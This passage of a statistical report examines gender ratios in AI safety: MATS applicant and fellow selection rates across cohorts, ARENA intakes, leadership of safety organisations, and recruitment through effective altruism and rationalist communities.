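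MATS ran two rounds a year until 2026. Winter 2023–24 was the fifth round and summer 2026 the tenth. For most of that time, mentors chose their own fellows. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, the programme's executives first picked the mentors, based partly on how much their research might reduce catastrophic risk and what "trusted experts" thought of it. Each mentor then chose from their own applicants, usually after setting them difficult questions or tasks. One mentor accepted 2.6% of applicants and another 33%.

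Under this arrangement, personal acquaintance could influence selection. One mentor who knew at least one applicant reported the conflict of interest to MATS. MATS asked the mentor to follow a rigorous process, which meant scoring applicants in a spreadsheet, and the mentor found it "kind of a pain".

According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, each research group still reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7 and 8. Cohort 9 added some central review, and cohort 10, in summer 2026, moved to a fully central process. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for that round:

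- 2,203 people applied, and 1,991 got through a first screening by a language model.
- Language models graded the rest of their materials against written criteria, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors.
- Mentors' groups followed up 519 of them, for example with a work test or an interview, and ranked 189.
- MATS offered places to 126 people and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

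MATS doesn't break these stages down by gender. If women did worse than men at the first screening and better with the mentors, the two effects could cancel out in the final figures.

### From applicants to mentors in winter 2023–24

The winter 2023–24 round is the only one with published gender ratios for applicants, fellows and mentors. There were 4.6 men for each woman among applicants (about 18% women), 4 among fellows (about 20%) and 12 among mentors (about 8%). A MATS commenter gave these figures in reply to the AE Studio survey, which reported nine men for each woman.

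MATS took 63 fellows from 429 applicants that winter. If everyone gave their gender, about 77 women applied and 12 or 13 got in, a selection rate of about 16%, compared with 14% for men. With so few women, the two-point difference is less than half its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so these figures are not evidence that mentors favoured either women or men.

The step from fellows to mentors looks much worse for women, but it involves very few people. Rocket and colleagues list 23 mentors, so a ratio of 12 men to 1 woman means about two were women. Replacing one man with a woman would have brought the ratio down to about seven to one. If women had been 20% of the people qualified to be mentors, a random choice of 23 would have included two or fewer women about 13% of the time.

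The gap between fellows and mentors, if real, has several possible causes. Mentors need research experience, so most entered the field earlier than the fellows, when fewer women may have been applying. MATS also relied on the opinions of trusted experts, which favours people those experts already know, and seven of the 23 mentors had mentored for MATS before. Women may also have left research before becoming senior enough to mentor. To separate these causes, MATS would have to follow the men and women of one cohort for several years, which it could probably do because it already collects information on its alumni's careers.

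### Selection rates in four later rounds

The later figures come from an analysis that MATS (2026) produced in May 2026 to help design its autumn round. It has no named author. It uses the first person, and a note about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding agent did at least some of the work. The commentary also contains mistakes. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but the table above that remark shows the share falling from 44% to 35%. The counts are therefore more reliable than the conclusions drawn from them.

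This is the gender table, without non-binary applicants:

| Cohort | Men applied | Men who succeeded | Women applied | Women who succeeded | Men per woman, applicants | Men per woman, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 377 | 31 (8.2%) | 126 | 14 (11.1%) | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 597 | 42 (7.0%) | 228 | 12 (5.3%) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 9 (winter 2025–26) | 484 | 45 (9.3%) | 205 | 21 (10.2%) | 2.4 | 2.1 |
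| 10 (summer 2026) | 918 | 76 (8.3%) | 430 | 30 (7.0%) | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| All four | 2,376 | 194 (8.2%) | 989 | 77 (7.8%) | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Another 70 applicants were non-binary, and seven of them (10%) succeeded. The 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 19%, so we can conclude little about whether they fared better or worse than men and women.

The meaning of "succeeded" varies slightly between rows. It is based on a column in MATS's data called "passed_mentors_bar", which MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* describes as a proxy for acceptance in cohorts 7 and 8 and as true offer data in cohort 9. In cohort 10, it could count the 126 people who received offers or all 189 whom mentors ranked. The table includes 107 successful applicants from that cohort whose gender is known, including one non-binary person. That is 85% of the people with offers or 57% of those ranked.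 MATS knows the gender of 62% of all applicants in that cohort, which is closer to 57%, so the larger group fits better and some of the "successes" were probably on the waiting list.

Cohort 8 looks worst for women. Men succeeded 7.0% of the time and women 5.3%, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. To see how easily chance could produce that, suppose that men and women really had the same selection rate, *p*. The best estimate of *p* is the rate for both groups together, 54 successes out of 825 applicants, or 6.5%. The standard error of the gap is then

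√[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/597 + 1/228)] = 1.9 percentage points

The gap divided by its standard error, *z*, is about 0.9. Statisticians usually want a *z* of about 2 before they treat a difference as more than chance. If selection rates were equal, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in more than a third of rounds.

Women succeeded slightly more often than men in cohort 9 (*z* of about 0.4). Women also did better in cohort 7, and men did better in cohort 10, but no gap in the table exceeds one standard error. If each cohort had accepted men and women at the same rate, about 80 women would have succeeded over the four rounds, compared with the actual 77.

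A single round is too small to rule out a serious bias. On cohort 8's figures alone, men's true selection rate could have been as much as 2.5 times women's. Across the four rounds together, men's selection rate was 1.05 times women's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.35. Even at the top of that interval, selection would raise a ratio of 2.6 men per woman among applicants to only 3.5 among those selected, far below nine.

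### Applicants of unknown gender

The main weakness in these figures is missing data. MATS knows the gender of only 3,435 (59%) of the 5,838 people who completed applications in these four rounds. The missing data matter most for cohort 9, in which at least 117 applicants succeeded but only 68 of them appear in the gender table. The gender of at least 49 successful applicants is therefore unknown, and that is more than twice the number of women known to have succeeded.

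The missing answers could hide a large bias only if they followed an odd pattern. If all 49 of those people were men, and applicants of unknown gender otherwise had the same mix of men and women as everyone else, men's selection rate in cohort 9 would have been about 1.9 times women's. That would be a serious disparity, but far short of the 3.5 times needed to turn a ratio of 2.6 into nine. It also assumes that successful women always gave their gender while dozens of successful men did not. A less extreme pattern is possible and could easily hide a modest advantage for either group.

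### What equal selection rates can't settle

Equal rates could still hide bias if the women who applied were stronger than the men. MATS could check for this by comparing mentors' ratings of male and female fellows, which its analysis doesn't do. Mentors rated fellows in cohorts 6 to 9 on their knowledge of their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. If the women tended to be rated higher, they had probably been held to a higher standard for admission. The test would be imperfect, because a mentor who undervalued women as applicants might also undervalue them as fellows.

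Mentors' ratings of fellows cast doubt on one of MATS's selection criteria. In cohorts 7 to 9, applicants took a programming test run by the company CodeSignal. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one between 70% and 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among fellows, test scores had almost no positive relationship with mentors' ratings. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

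A test like that could keep women out without helping to find better researchers if women who apply score lower than men on average, but it is unknown whether they do. The correlations could also be weak because most people who got in had good scores, which makes the effect of the skill hard to detect. The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. Any effect the test had on women was too small to produce a clear gap in overall selection rates.

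MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other kind of reference, and the analysis suggests pointing such references out to reviewers. That would help applicants who already know people in the field. If women are less likely to have those contacts, the change could lower their selection rate, so MATS would do well to recheck the gender figures afterwards.

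The test also can't detect small disadvantages that add up over a career. A senior researcher has usually been selected several times, for a course, a fellowship, a job and a promotion. If men's selection rate were 1.35 times women's at each of these four steps, a ratio of 2.6 men per woman would become 8.6. A selection rate 1.35 times as high is at the extreme end of what the MATS data allow, and nothing in them suggests that the real figure is so high. Still, one programme's admissions data can't rule out that some employers in the field disadvantage women.

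### Central review in summer 2026

In cohort 10, MATS introduced a selection process it describes as more centralised and "partially-blinded", meaning that reviewers did not see some information about applicants. In that cohort, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men who applied succeeded, compared with 8.4% of women and 8.1% of men in the three earlier rounds combined. If reviewers had been marking women down for being women, hiding their gender should have raised women's selection rate relative to men's, but it fell.

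Relative to men, women did 1.6 percentage points worse than before. The margin of error is about four points either way, so the change could be due to chance, and the data are also consistent with a two-point improvement for women. MATS similarly concludes that central review brought no dramatic shift by gender.

The effect of blinding is hard to isolate because MATS introduced language-model grading at the same time, and the meaning of "success" may also have changed. Mentors still made the final choice after interviewing or testing some of the candidates, so they could learn candidates' gender even if the earlier reviewers could not.

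A selection process can also treat one gender worse without anyone knowing an applicant's gender. About three-quarters of applicants selected the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models. Half of the central score on that track was for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the mentor's, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants each earned 8 out of 10 for research, the one from a directly relevant field would get 4 points towards the total and the one from a distant field would get 2.4. If women more often come from outside computing, this rule would lower their average score. The rule may still be sensible, since someone with relevant experience needs less training.

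The choice of track can have a similar effect. In cohort 10, mentors ranked 8.7% of applicants who chose the empirical track, but only 6.7% of those who chose policy and strategy. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to apply for policy instead of empirical work, the overall share of women ranked would be about 0.4 points lower than that of men, even if every mentor treated them equally. That is nearly a third of the gap in cohort 10. This estimate is simplified, because applicants could choose several tracks.

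Grading by language models might also discourage women from applying. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* reports a preregistered online experiment in which participants prepared job applications and decided whether to submit them under different kinds of evaluation. Fewer applied when a language model was involved, and the drop was larger among women. The effect came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Selection rates can't capture this effect because they only cover people who applied. At MATS, women's share of applicants rose in cohort 10, but it might have risen more under human review, and applicants may not have known how much of the grading would be automated.

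### More women among applicants

In MATS's records, the gender balance has changed most among applicants. Counting only men and women, women made up 18% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and 28% in summer 2024. Their share fell to 25% in cohort 7, then rose to 28%, 30% and 32% in the next three rounds.

The summer 2024 figure is the least certain. MATS's 2026 analysis omits cohort 6, the summer 2024 round, because that round "didn't collect demographics". But the MATS commenter gave a ratio of 2.6 for the round in 2024, and later described the interests of 719 people who had applied in summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 and shared their gender. So MATS must have had gender data for some of the summer applicants, perhaps from an optional form that the 2026 analysis didn't use.

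The 2026 gender table includes 517 people from winter 2024–25, cohort 7. If all of them were among the 719, only about 200 of the 719 came from summer 2024, a round in which 1,184 people completed applications. For a random sample of 200, a ratio of 2.6 men per woman would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9 to 3.5. That whole range is below the previous winter's 4.6, so the jump in women's share looks real, provided that people who shared their gender were fairly typical. If women were more likely than men to share it, the true jump was smaller. Cohort 7, with 503 men and women and a ratio of 3.0, is firmer evidence that the pool had changed by late 2024.

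Women's share of applicants rose by seven percentage points from cohort 7 to cohort 10. This is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Over the same period, among applicants of known gender, the number of women more than tripled, from 126 to 430, while the number of men grew about two and a half times. The rise is easy to miss when comparing neighbouring cohorts. Between cohorts 8 and 9, for example, the ratio of men to women fell from 2.6 to 2.4, which is less than one standard error.

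MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of cohort 10's applicants had applied before, so some people appear in more than one row of the gender table. MATS also stored its gender data in different places in different rounds, and a change in the form could affect who answers. Gender is missing for about 40% of applicants, so a change in who answers could account for part of the rise.

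By summer 2026, women's share of applicants was higher than their share of machine learning alone would suggest. At most 37% of cohort 10's applicants chose one of the two governance tracks, policy and strategy or technical governance. Doctorate figures give baselines of 21% women in technical work and 42.5% in governance, so a pool with that mix would be about 29% women. The actual figure was 32%. The comparison is loose because the doctorate figures are American and about half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, but women don't seem to be avoiding the programme.

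That was less clear in winter 2023–24, when the applicant ratio of 4.6 men to each woman was slightly above the four to one expected of a technical group. Researchers already in the field by early 2024 had probably entered from applicant pools at least that male. This helps explain why men make up a larger share of established researchers than of newcomers, even if women didn't leave in large numbers. Departures may also have contributed, and the makeup of the applicant pools alone can't account for a ratio of nine to one.

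Future rounds will be harder to compare with these. MATS (2026) added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations for its autumn 2026 round, the first under a schedule of three rounds a year. Women earn more than half of US doctorates in the biological sciences, so a biosecurity track could raise women's share of applicants even if their share of those applying to work on AI stayed the same.

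### Interpretability and governance

The 719 applicants who shared their gender also marked which research topics interested them. For each topic, the MATS commenter compared the percentages of men and women who chose it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings, was the topic most skewed towards men, and AI governance was the most skewed towards women. Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together for mutual benefit, also attracted a larger percentage of women than of men.

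Men outnumbered women among these applicants by between 2.6 and 3 to 1, so a topic could interest a larger share of women than of men and still have more men in it. If 40% of women and 25% of men had chosen governance, about 1.7 men would have been interested in it for each woman. For the numbers to be equal, women would have had to choose governance at nearly three times the rate men did.

MATS's commenter suggested that the pattern comes from applicants' degrees and jobs. Interpretability attracts people from software engineering and physics, which the commenter put at about 80% male, and from mathematics, at about 60%. Governance attracts people from the humanities, which are about 60% female. This is plausible, and the physics figure closely matches the American doctorate figures. But the percentages describe whole professions and subjects, and MATS applicants from those fields may have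 a different gender mix. Comparing men and women with the same degree would test the idea. Training would be the better explanation if female physicists chose interpretability as often as male physicists did, but if they chose it less often, interests would differ even among people with the same training.

A surplus of women in the humanities doesn't obviously explain cooperative AI's appeal to women, because much of the work uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The commenter connected this appeal with the women in AE Studio's survey, who leaned slightly more towards coexisting with AI systems than controlling them, but the survey had only about a dozen women.

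Given these differences in interest, MATS may have attracted more women simply by offering more governance research. In winter 2023–24, interpretability featured in 52% of fellows' final presentations. The changes Rocket and colleagues planned for later rounds included supporting governance mentors and reducing the dominance of interpretability, and women's share jumped in the next round.

New governance places can't easily explain all of the rise, though. Suppose women's share of technical applicants had stayed at its winter 2023–24 level of 18%, while 42.5% of governance applicants were women. For women's overall share to reach 28% in summer 2024 and 32% in summer 2026, governance applicants would have had to make up about 40% and 57% of the pool, respectively. No more than 37% of the summer 2026 applicants chose a governance track, and many of them probably chose a technical one as well.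 Unless well over half of the governance applicants were women, women's share must have risen among technical applicants too. MATS has the data to settle this by breaking down gender by track.

### Women at ARENA

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine learning skills for safety research, reports that women made up six of the 27 participants (22%) in its sixth round, ten of 29 (34%) in its seventh and seven of 26 (27%) in its eighth, in May and June 2026. The groups are so small that the fall in the latest round amounts to two or three people.

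The three ARENA intakes had 23 women among 82 participants, or 28%. If everyone else was a man, that is 2.6 men for each woman, almost the same as the 2.5 among successful MATS applicants. ARENA is entirely technical, so governance research can't be the reason its ratio is well below four to one. It advertises fairly narrowly, through the 80,000 Hours job board, its own mailing list and other AI safety channels, and chooses people with a coding test and interviews. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, but without their gender breakdown it is impossible to tell whether more women applied than expected from their share of the machine learning field or whether women did unusually well in selection.

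## Women in the leadership of safety organisations

A woman leads at least one of nine well-known AI safety organisations outside the AI companies, and men lead at least five. Official pages or news reports make the gender of these six heads clear. Their ratio of five men to one woman falls between the two to one among recent MATS applicants and the 12 to one among MATS mentors in winter 2023–24, but with so few people it could easily have matched either.

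### Nine organisations

The count includes one leader per organisation, normally the chief executive or executive director, based on the latest official page or announcement up to 5 December 2026. Leaders are classified as women or men only where an official page or an established news outlet uses "she" or "he" for them, never from a name or photograph. The count excludes the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it doesn't cover the whole field.

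| Organisation | Head | Gender | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes, chief executive | Woman | February 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, chief executive | Man | May 2024 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Malo Bourgon, chief executive | Man | June 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks, executive director | Man | June 2026 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, at UC Berkeley | Mark Nitzberg, executive director | Man | July 2026 |
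| UK AI Security Institute | Henry de Zoete, director | Man | November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive | Unknown | November 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, chief executive | Unknown | November 2026 |
| GovAI, which studies AI governance | Ben Garfinkel, executive director | Unknown | November 2026 |

The pronouns come from METR's *Beth Barnes*, Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Malo Bourgon*, MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, FAR.AI's profile *Mark Nitzberg* and, for de Zoete, Trendall's (2026) *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, FAR.AI's *Team* and GovAI's *Team* contain no pronouns for the organisations' heads.

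Two organisations have more than one person who could count as the head. The Center for Human-Compatible AI also has a director, Stuart Russell. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stuart Russell* uses no pronoun for Russell, so counting Russell instead of Nitzberg would leave one woman, four men and four unknowns. For the AI Security Institute, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) lists both de Zoete and Nate Burnikell as directors. Both are men, so the choice between them doesn't change the count.

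One of the six heads of known gender is a woman (17%). Women's share of all nine heads is between 11% and 44%, depending on the gender of the other three. A single appointment can change the share substantially. Among the six, replacing Barnes with a man would reduce it to zero, and replacing Shlegeris with a woman would double it to 33%.

Even if all three unknown heads are men, the count is no evidence that women lead organisations less often than their share of the field would predict. If boards had picked nine heads at random from a group that was 20% women, about the baseline for technical research, there would be a 44% chance of picking one woman or none. With the 30% baseline for the wider workforce, that chance is still 20%. The count also can't confirm the nine-to-one ratio in AE Studio's survey, because it fits 10% women as well as 20%.

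### Research, policy and operations

Counting only the heads of organisations could miss a shortage of women in one kind of role, because a head may do little research and a senior researcher may have no say over budgets. But pronouns establish the gender of only five people now in senior posts below the head at these organisations.

Four of the five leaders described here are men. Devin Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety in June 2026 and leads its research mission, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Phil Lau runs operations there, as the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced later that month. Chris Painter is METR's president and works with governments and AI companies, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. Nate Burnikell is the AI Security Institute's chief strategy officer, according to the UK government's biography, *Nate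 Burnikell*. The one woman, Rochelle Nadhiri, has a communications job as head of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety.

The count includes one man leading research, one man running operations, and two men and one woman in policy, strategy and communications. That is far too few people to tell whether women are more common in one kind of role. The organisations' pages give no pronoun for most other senior staff, including the heads of research and operations at Apollo and GovAI, and four of the five leaders in MIRI's *Team*.

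Job titles are also a poor guide to who directs research. Barnes counts as an executive, but she oversees the technical team that designs and runs METR's evaluations of AI models, and she previously worked on alignment at OpenAI.

Until the end of September 2026, a woman, Jade Leung, also held one of the most senior technical posts in the field, as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. She helped build the institute's technical research capability. She stepped back from full-time work because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains an adviser and vice-chair, but the count covers only executive posts, so her exclusion leaves one man as the only research leader of known gender.

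Staff pages can lag behind such changes. In November, GovAI's page still listed Leung's old job. The count leaves out Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist in May according to Forethought's *Ryan Greenblatt*, because by November METR listed him among its technical staff.

Lisa Thiergart founded MIRI's technical governance team in February 2024 and led it, but MIRI now describes her as a former research lead. Senior people often join and leave these organisations, so her case and Leung's do not show that women leave research leadership sooner than men. At the AI Security Institute, for example, interim director Adam Beaumont returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in 2026 (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026), and one of the institute's recruitment pages lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist.

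A count of leaders can change quickly. In June, the AI Security Institute advertised a post, *Chief Research Officer*, that would lead the organisation jointly with the director. Filling it would give the institute a second head, with direct responsibility for research.

### Who appears in the news

Leaders often speak for the field in public. Hobbhahn, for example, testified to the US Senate about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. If most leaders are men, the public will probably hear about the field mostly from men.

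The best recent figures on this cover AI as a whole. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) analysed more than 78,000 US news articles about AI. It found that men were cited as experts 4.3 times as often as women and named in headlines 14.6 times as often.

The ratio for experts matches the 4.3 men per woman among people who earned US doctorates in AI and machine learning in 2024, so journalists could have reached it by quoting AI researchers without regard to gender. But news stories about AI also quote lawyers, economists and doctors, and women are a larger share of those professions than of machine learning. If many of the experts came from such fields, women were quoted less often than their share of those fields would predict.

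These figures also measure how often people appear, which can differ greatly from how many people appear. If reporters quote ten women and nine men once each, and a tenth man 34 times, men get 43 citations and women get ten, even though equal numbers of each were quoted. A few famous executives could have a similar effect on headlines, which may be why the headline ratio is more than three times the expert ratio.

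The Shorenstein Center also surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and found that few often saw women appear as experts in AI news. Neither the survey nor the news analysis separates AI safety from the rest of AI, so women could be more or less visible in safety coverage than in AI coverage overall.

### Why leadership can trail behind recruitment

Because most leaders joined years ago, women's share of leaders can lag behind their share of newcomers even when promotion is equal. A simplified example gives an idea of the size of this lag. Suppose 100 people join a field every year and nobody leaves. For the first ten years, ten of each year's newcomers are women. From the eleventh year on, 30 are. One in ten people, whether women or men, becomes a leader after five years. At the end of year 13, the field looks like this:

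| Group | People | Women | Women's share | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, years 11 to 13 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Everyone in the field | 1,300 | 190 | 15% | 5.8 |
| Leaders | 80 | 8 | 10% | 9 |

All 80 leaders joined in the first eight years, when women were 10% of newcomers, so the change in recruitment hasn't yet affected the share of women among them. That share rises slowly, to only 17% by the end of year 20, after ten years of the new recruitment.

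Real organisations would probably change faster than this, because leaders leave and others replace them. Promotion can also take much less than five years in a young field. Thiergart joined MIRI as a research manager in summer 2023, after a MATS fellowship, and was leading her new team by the following February. Bourgon's career fits the example better. He joined MIRI in 2012 and worked as a programme management analyst and then chief operating officer before he became chief executive.

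Women's share of leaders could be just as low for other reasons, so a count of leaders alone can't be used to identify the cause. Suppose women had been 20% of newcomers every year. If men were 2.25 times as likely as women to be promoted, there would again be nine men for each woman among leaders. The same would happen with equal promotion rates if 90% of men but only 40% of women stayed for the five years it takes to become a leader.

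Researchers could use staff records to distinguish between lag, unequal promotion and unequal departure. They would first compare leaders with everyone who has been in the field for at least five years. If promotion were unequal, women would be 20% of these long-serving staff but only 10% of leaders. With either lag or unequal departure, they would be 10% of both groups. To separate lag from departure, researchers would also need to know who joined each year and who has since left. If women were 10% of the people who joined at least five years ago, lag is the explanation. If they were 20%, women have left at a higher rate than men.

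The records would have to track people across employers, because a researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company's safety team hasn't left the field. They should also include the reason for leaving, since otherwise a woman who leaves because of harassment would be recorded the same way as one who leaves for a better job.

Even with good records, a study could only detect large differences in promotion. If 20% of men and 10% of women became leaders, it would need about 100 women and 400 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Those 500 people would be nearly half of the 1,100 counted in the field in 2025. If the rates were 15% and 10%, the study would need about 1,900 people, more than the 2025 count.

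Promotion also had little to do with how some of these leaders got their jobs. Kim came to the Center for AI Safety from Elon Musk's company xAI, where he worked on its Grok models, and Lau had been head of operations in a research and development organisation at Google. For outside hires like these, the makeup of past MATS rounds matters less than who was on the shortlist. Barnes, Hobbhahn and Gleave founded or co-founded the organisations they lead, for which they needed money and colleagues willing to join them. Finding out whether women have the same chance of becoming leaders in this way would require funders' records of who asked for money to start an organisation and who received it.

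## Recruitment through effective altruism

Many early AI safety staff came from effective altruism (EA), which has about 2.6 men for each woman. The ratio is about four to one in machine learning, judging by new doctorates, and about nine to one among surveyed alignment researchers. Alignment is therefore much more male than EA as a whole, so if it did inherit its gender imbalance, that imbalance must have come from a particular part of EA or from the neighbouring rationalist community.

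### The EA Survey

The best data on EA's membership come from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 1,916 gave their gender. Of those, 68.8% were men, 26.3% were women, 4% were non-binary and 0.9% described their gender in their own words. EA has no membership list, so nobody knows how representative the respondents are. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

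Women's share was 22.5% in 2014 and 29.8% in 2018. It has since fluctuated without a clear trend, at 26.5% in 2020, 29.3% in 2022 and 26.3% in 2024. The latest fall is larger than chance would usually produce (*z* of about 2.3), but the number of people giving their gender fell by 41% between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, so the mix of respondents may have changed more than EA did.

The survey's results also depend on who advertises it. About 15% of the 2024 respondents found it through Astral Codex Ten (ACX), a blog popular with rationalists. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* puts the blog's readers at 87.8% male and 12.1% female in early 2025. If the EA Survey respondents who came from the blog had that mix, women made up about 29% of the other respondents.

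About 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 14% in the UK, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in other countries. Men outnumbered everyone else by roughly two to one in each region. The samples for most individual countries and cities are too small to compare.

Women make up a larger share of people who joined EA recently than of those who joined earlier, and the newest members are the most balanced group. EA may have started to attract more women, or it may always have attracted them but lost them faster than men, so that few remain from the earlier years.

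### What EA's overall ratio can explain

If alignment researchers were a random sample of the men and women in EA, about 32 of the 116 men and women in AE Studio's alignment survey would have been women, but only about 12 were. The probability of getting so few by chance is less than one in ten thousand. If all alignment researchers came from EA, men in EA would have to be about 3.5 times as likely as women in EA to go into alignment research for the field to have nine men for every woman.

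AE Studio's companion survey of EA found about two men for every woman, which makes the gap look even wider. The survey excluded alignment researchers, which made EA look less male, but probably not by much. If one in ten EA members worked on alignment and 10% of those were women, excluding them would lower EA's ratio of men to women only from 2.6 to 2.4.

The gender ratio among MATS applicants is much closer to that of EA as a whole, with 2.6 men for each woman in summer 2024 and 2.1 two years later. So the inheritance argument fits newcomers to the field better than established researchers, whose imbalance it was meant to explain.

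### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

Men and women tend to find EA in different ways. The EA Survey gives the percentage of men and of women who first heard of EA through each source. Dividing the men's percentage by the women's, then multiplying by 2.6, the overall ratio of men to women in EA, gives the approximate number of men per woman who first heard of EA through that source.

| Where people first heard of EA | Men | Women | Men per woman |
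|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 15.2% | 25.5% | 1.6 |
| Local or university EA group | 7.2% | 11.4% | 1.7 |
| 80,000 Hours | 14.3% | 19.5% | 1.9 |
| Podcast | 8.3% | 4.4% | 4.9 |
| GiveWell, a charity evaluator | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.6 |
| LessWrong | 7.7% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 9.9% | 3.4% | 7.6 |

Each of the last four ratios depends on only one or two dozen women. A second question, about what had been important in getting people involved, gives more reliable numbers because respondents could choose several answers. LessWrong was important for 24% of men and 11% of women, or about 5.5 men for each woman. ACX was important for 29% of men and 13% of women, or about 5.7 men for each woman. Someone with access to an earlier EA Survey, apparently the one from 2017, reported a similar result in a comment on *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?*. Men were 85% of the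 EA members who used LessWrong, and 73% of EA members overall.

Women, by contrast, were more likely than men to cite personal contact with people in EA (52% against 43%) and EAGx, a series of regional conferences (19% against 13%). This is some evidence against the theory that mostly male personal networks keep women out. Friends and relatives were better than blogs and podcasts at introducing women to EA, although job openings could still circulate mainly among men.

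LessWrong was even more male when alignment research was getting started. Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* reports 972 men and 92 women among the site's respondents, or 10.6 to one. A 2023 survey of LessWrong users found 8.4 males for each female by sex at birth, but 4.9 men for each woman by current gender, counting trans women as women and trans men as men. The ACX figure of 7.3 is also based on sex, so a question about gender might have produced a lower ratio there too.

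If half of all alignment researchers came from EA at large and half from a readership like that of ACX, women would be about 20% of the field. If all of them came from such a readership, women would be about 12%, which is within the 6% to 17% range compatible with AE Studio's alignment survey. Recruitment from the rationalist community could therefore explain nearly all of the gap that EA leaves unexplained.

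AE Studio relied on LessWrong to recruit respondents, which could have produced much the same gender ratio even if the field is less male. To distinguish sampling bias from an imbalance inherited from effective altruism, a survey drawn from staff lists would also have to ask researchers how they first came across alignment.

If the rationalist version of the argument is right, the imbalance should be shrinking. In 2014, 39% of respondents to the EA Survey had first heard of EA through LessWrong. By 2024 the figure was below 10%. Over the same period, the share who had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours rose from between 3% and 5% to 16%, and among the newest members it was a quarter. Because the field once recruited from a forum with ten men per woman and now recruits through a careers service with two men per woman, its newcomers should be much less male than its veterans. The rise in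 women's share of MATS applicants fits this, though new governance places may explain part of the rise.

### Degrees, jobs and causes

Training could also explain part of the gap. Most people in EA aren't trained for technical research, and those who are trained are presumably more male than the rest. But even if there are four men for each woman among them, as there are among new doctorate recipients, the men would need to be more than twice as likely as the women to choose alignment for the ratio to reach nine to one.

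This effect overlaps with the rationalist one. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 56% of those who gave a field worked or studied in computing, so the gender imbalance in computing partly explains the one on LessWrong. Adding the two effects would count the same men twice.

Men and women in EA also plan different careers. In the 2024 EA Survey, men named research as their main way of having an impact more often than women did. Women more often named building organisations, building the EA community, or communications. They also chose government and policy more often, though that difference could be chance. A man and a woman who care equally about AI risk may therefore end up in different jobs. For example, he might test models and be counted as a researcher, while she might run a programme that trains model testers and not be counted.

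Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed the ratings that about 1,850 respondents gave to different causes, testing gender alongside age, ethnicity, student status, year of joining EA and engagement with it. Women and non-binary people gave higher priority than men to climate change and mental health. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, adds global poverty to that list and describes the effects of demographics as small compared with that of engagement. Highly engaged members would give 39% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, those chosen mainly for their effect on the far future, while less engaged members would give 30%. Men would give marginally more to these causes than other people would.

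Earlier results vary. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* found that being male predicted favouring longtermist causes over more immediate ones in the 2022 data. In *EA Survey 2020*, however, Moss found no gender difference in support for longtermist causes among more engaged members. AI risk is usually grouped with longtermist causes, so a large, stable gender gap in concern about it within EA looks unlikely.

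But alignment researchers aren't average members of EA, and a small difference in averages can produce a larger imbalance at the extremes. Suppose enthusiasm for alignment work follows a bell curve, men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation above women's, and only the keenest 2% of men enter the field. About 1.2% of women would meet the same threshold, so men would be 1.65 times as likely to enter. For men to be 3.5 times as likely, the averages would have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation. A gap that large should be easy to see in a survey of this size, at least if people's ratings of a cause reflect their willingness to work on it.

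Because Pedersen and Moss compared people with similar levels of engagement, they would also miss any effect of gender that works through engagement. If women are less likely than men to become deeply involved in EA, fewer of them will reach the group that cares most about AI risk, even if gender makes no difference within that group.

### Who came back in London

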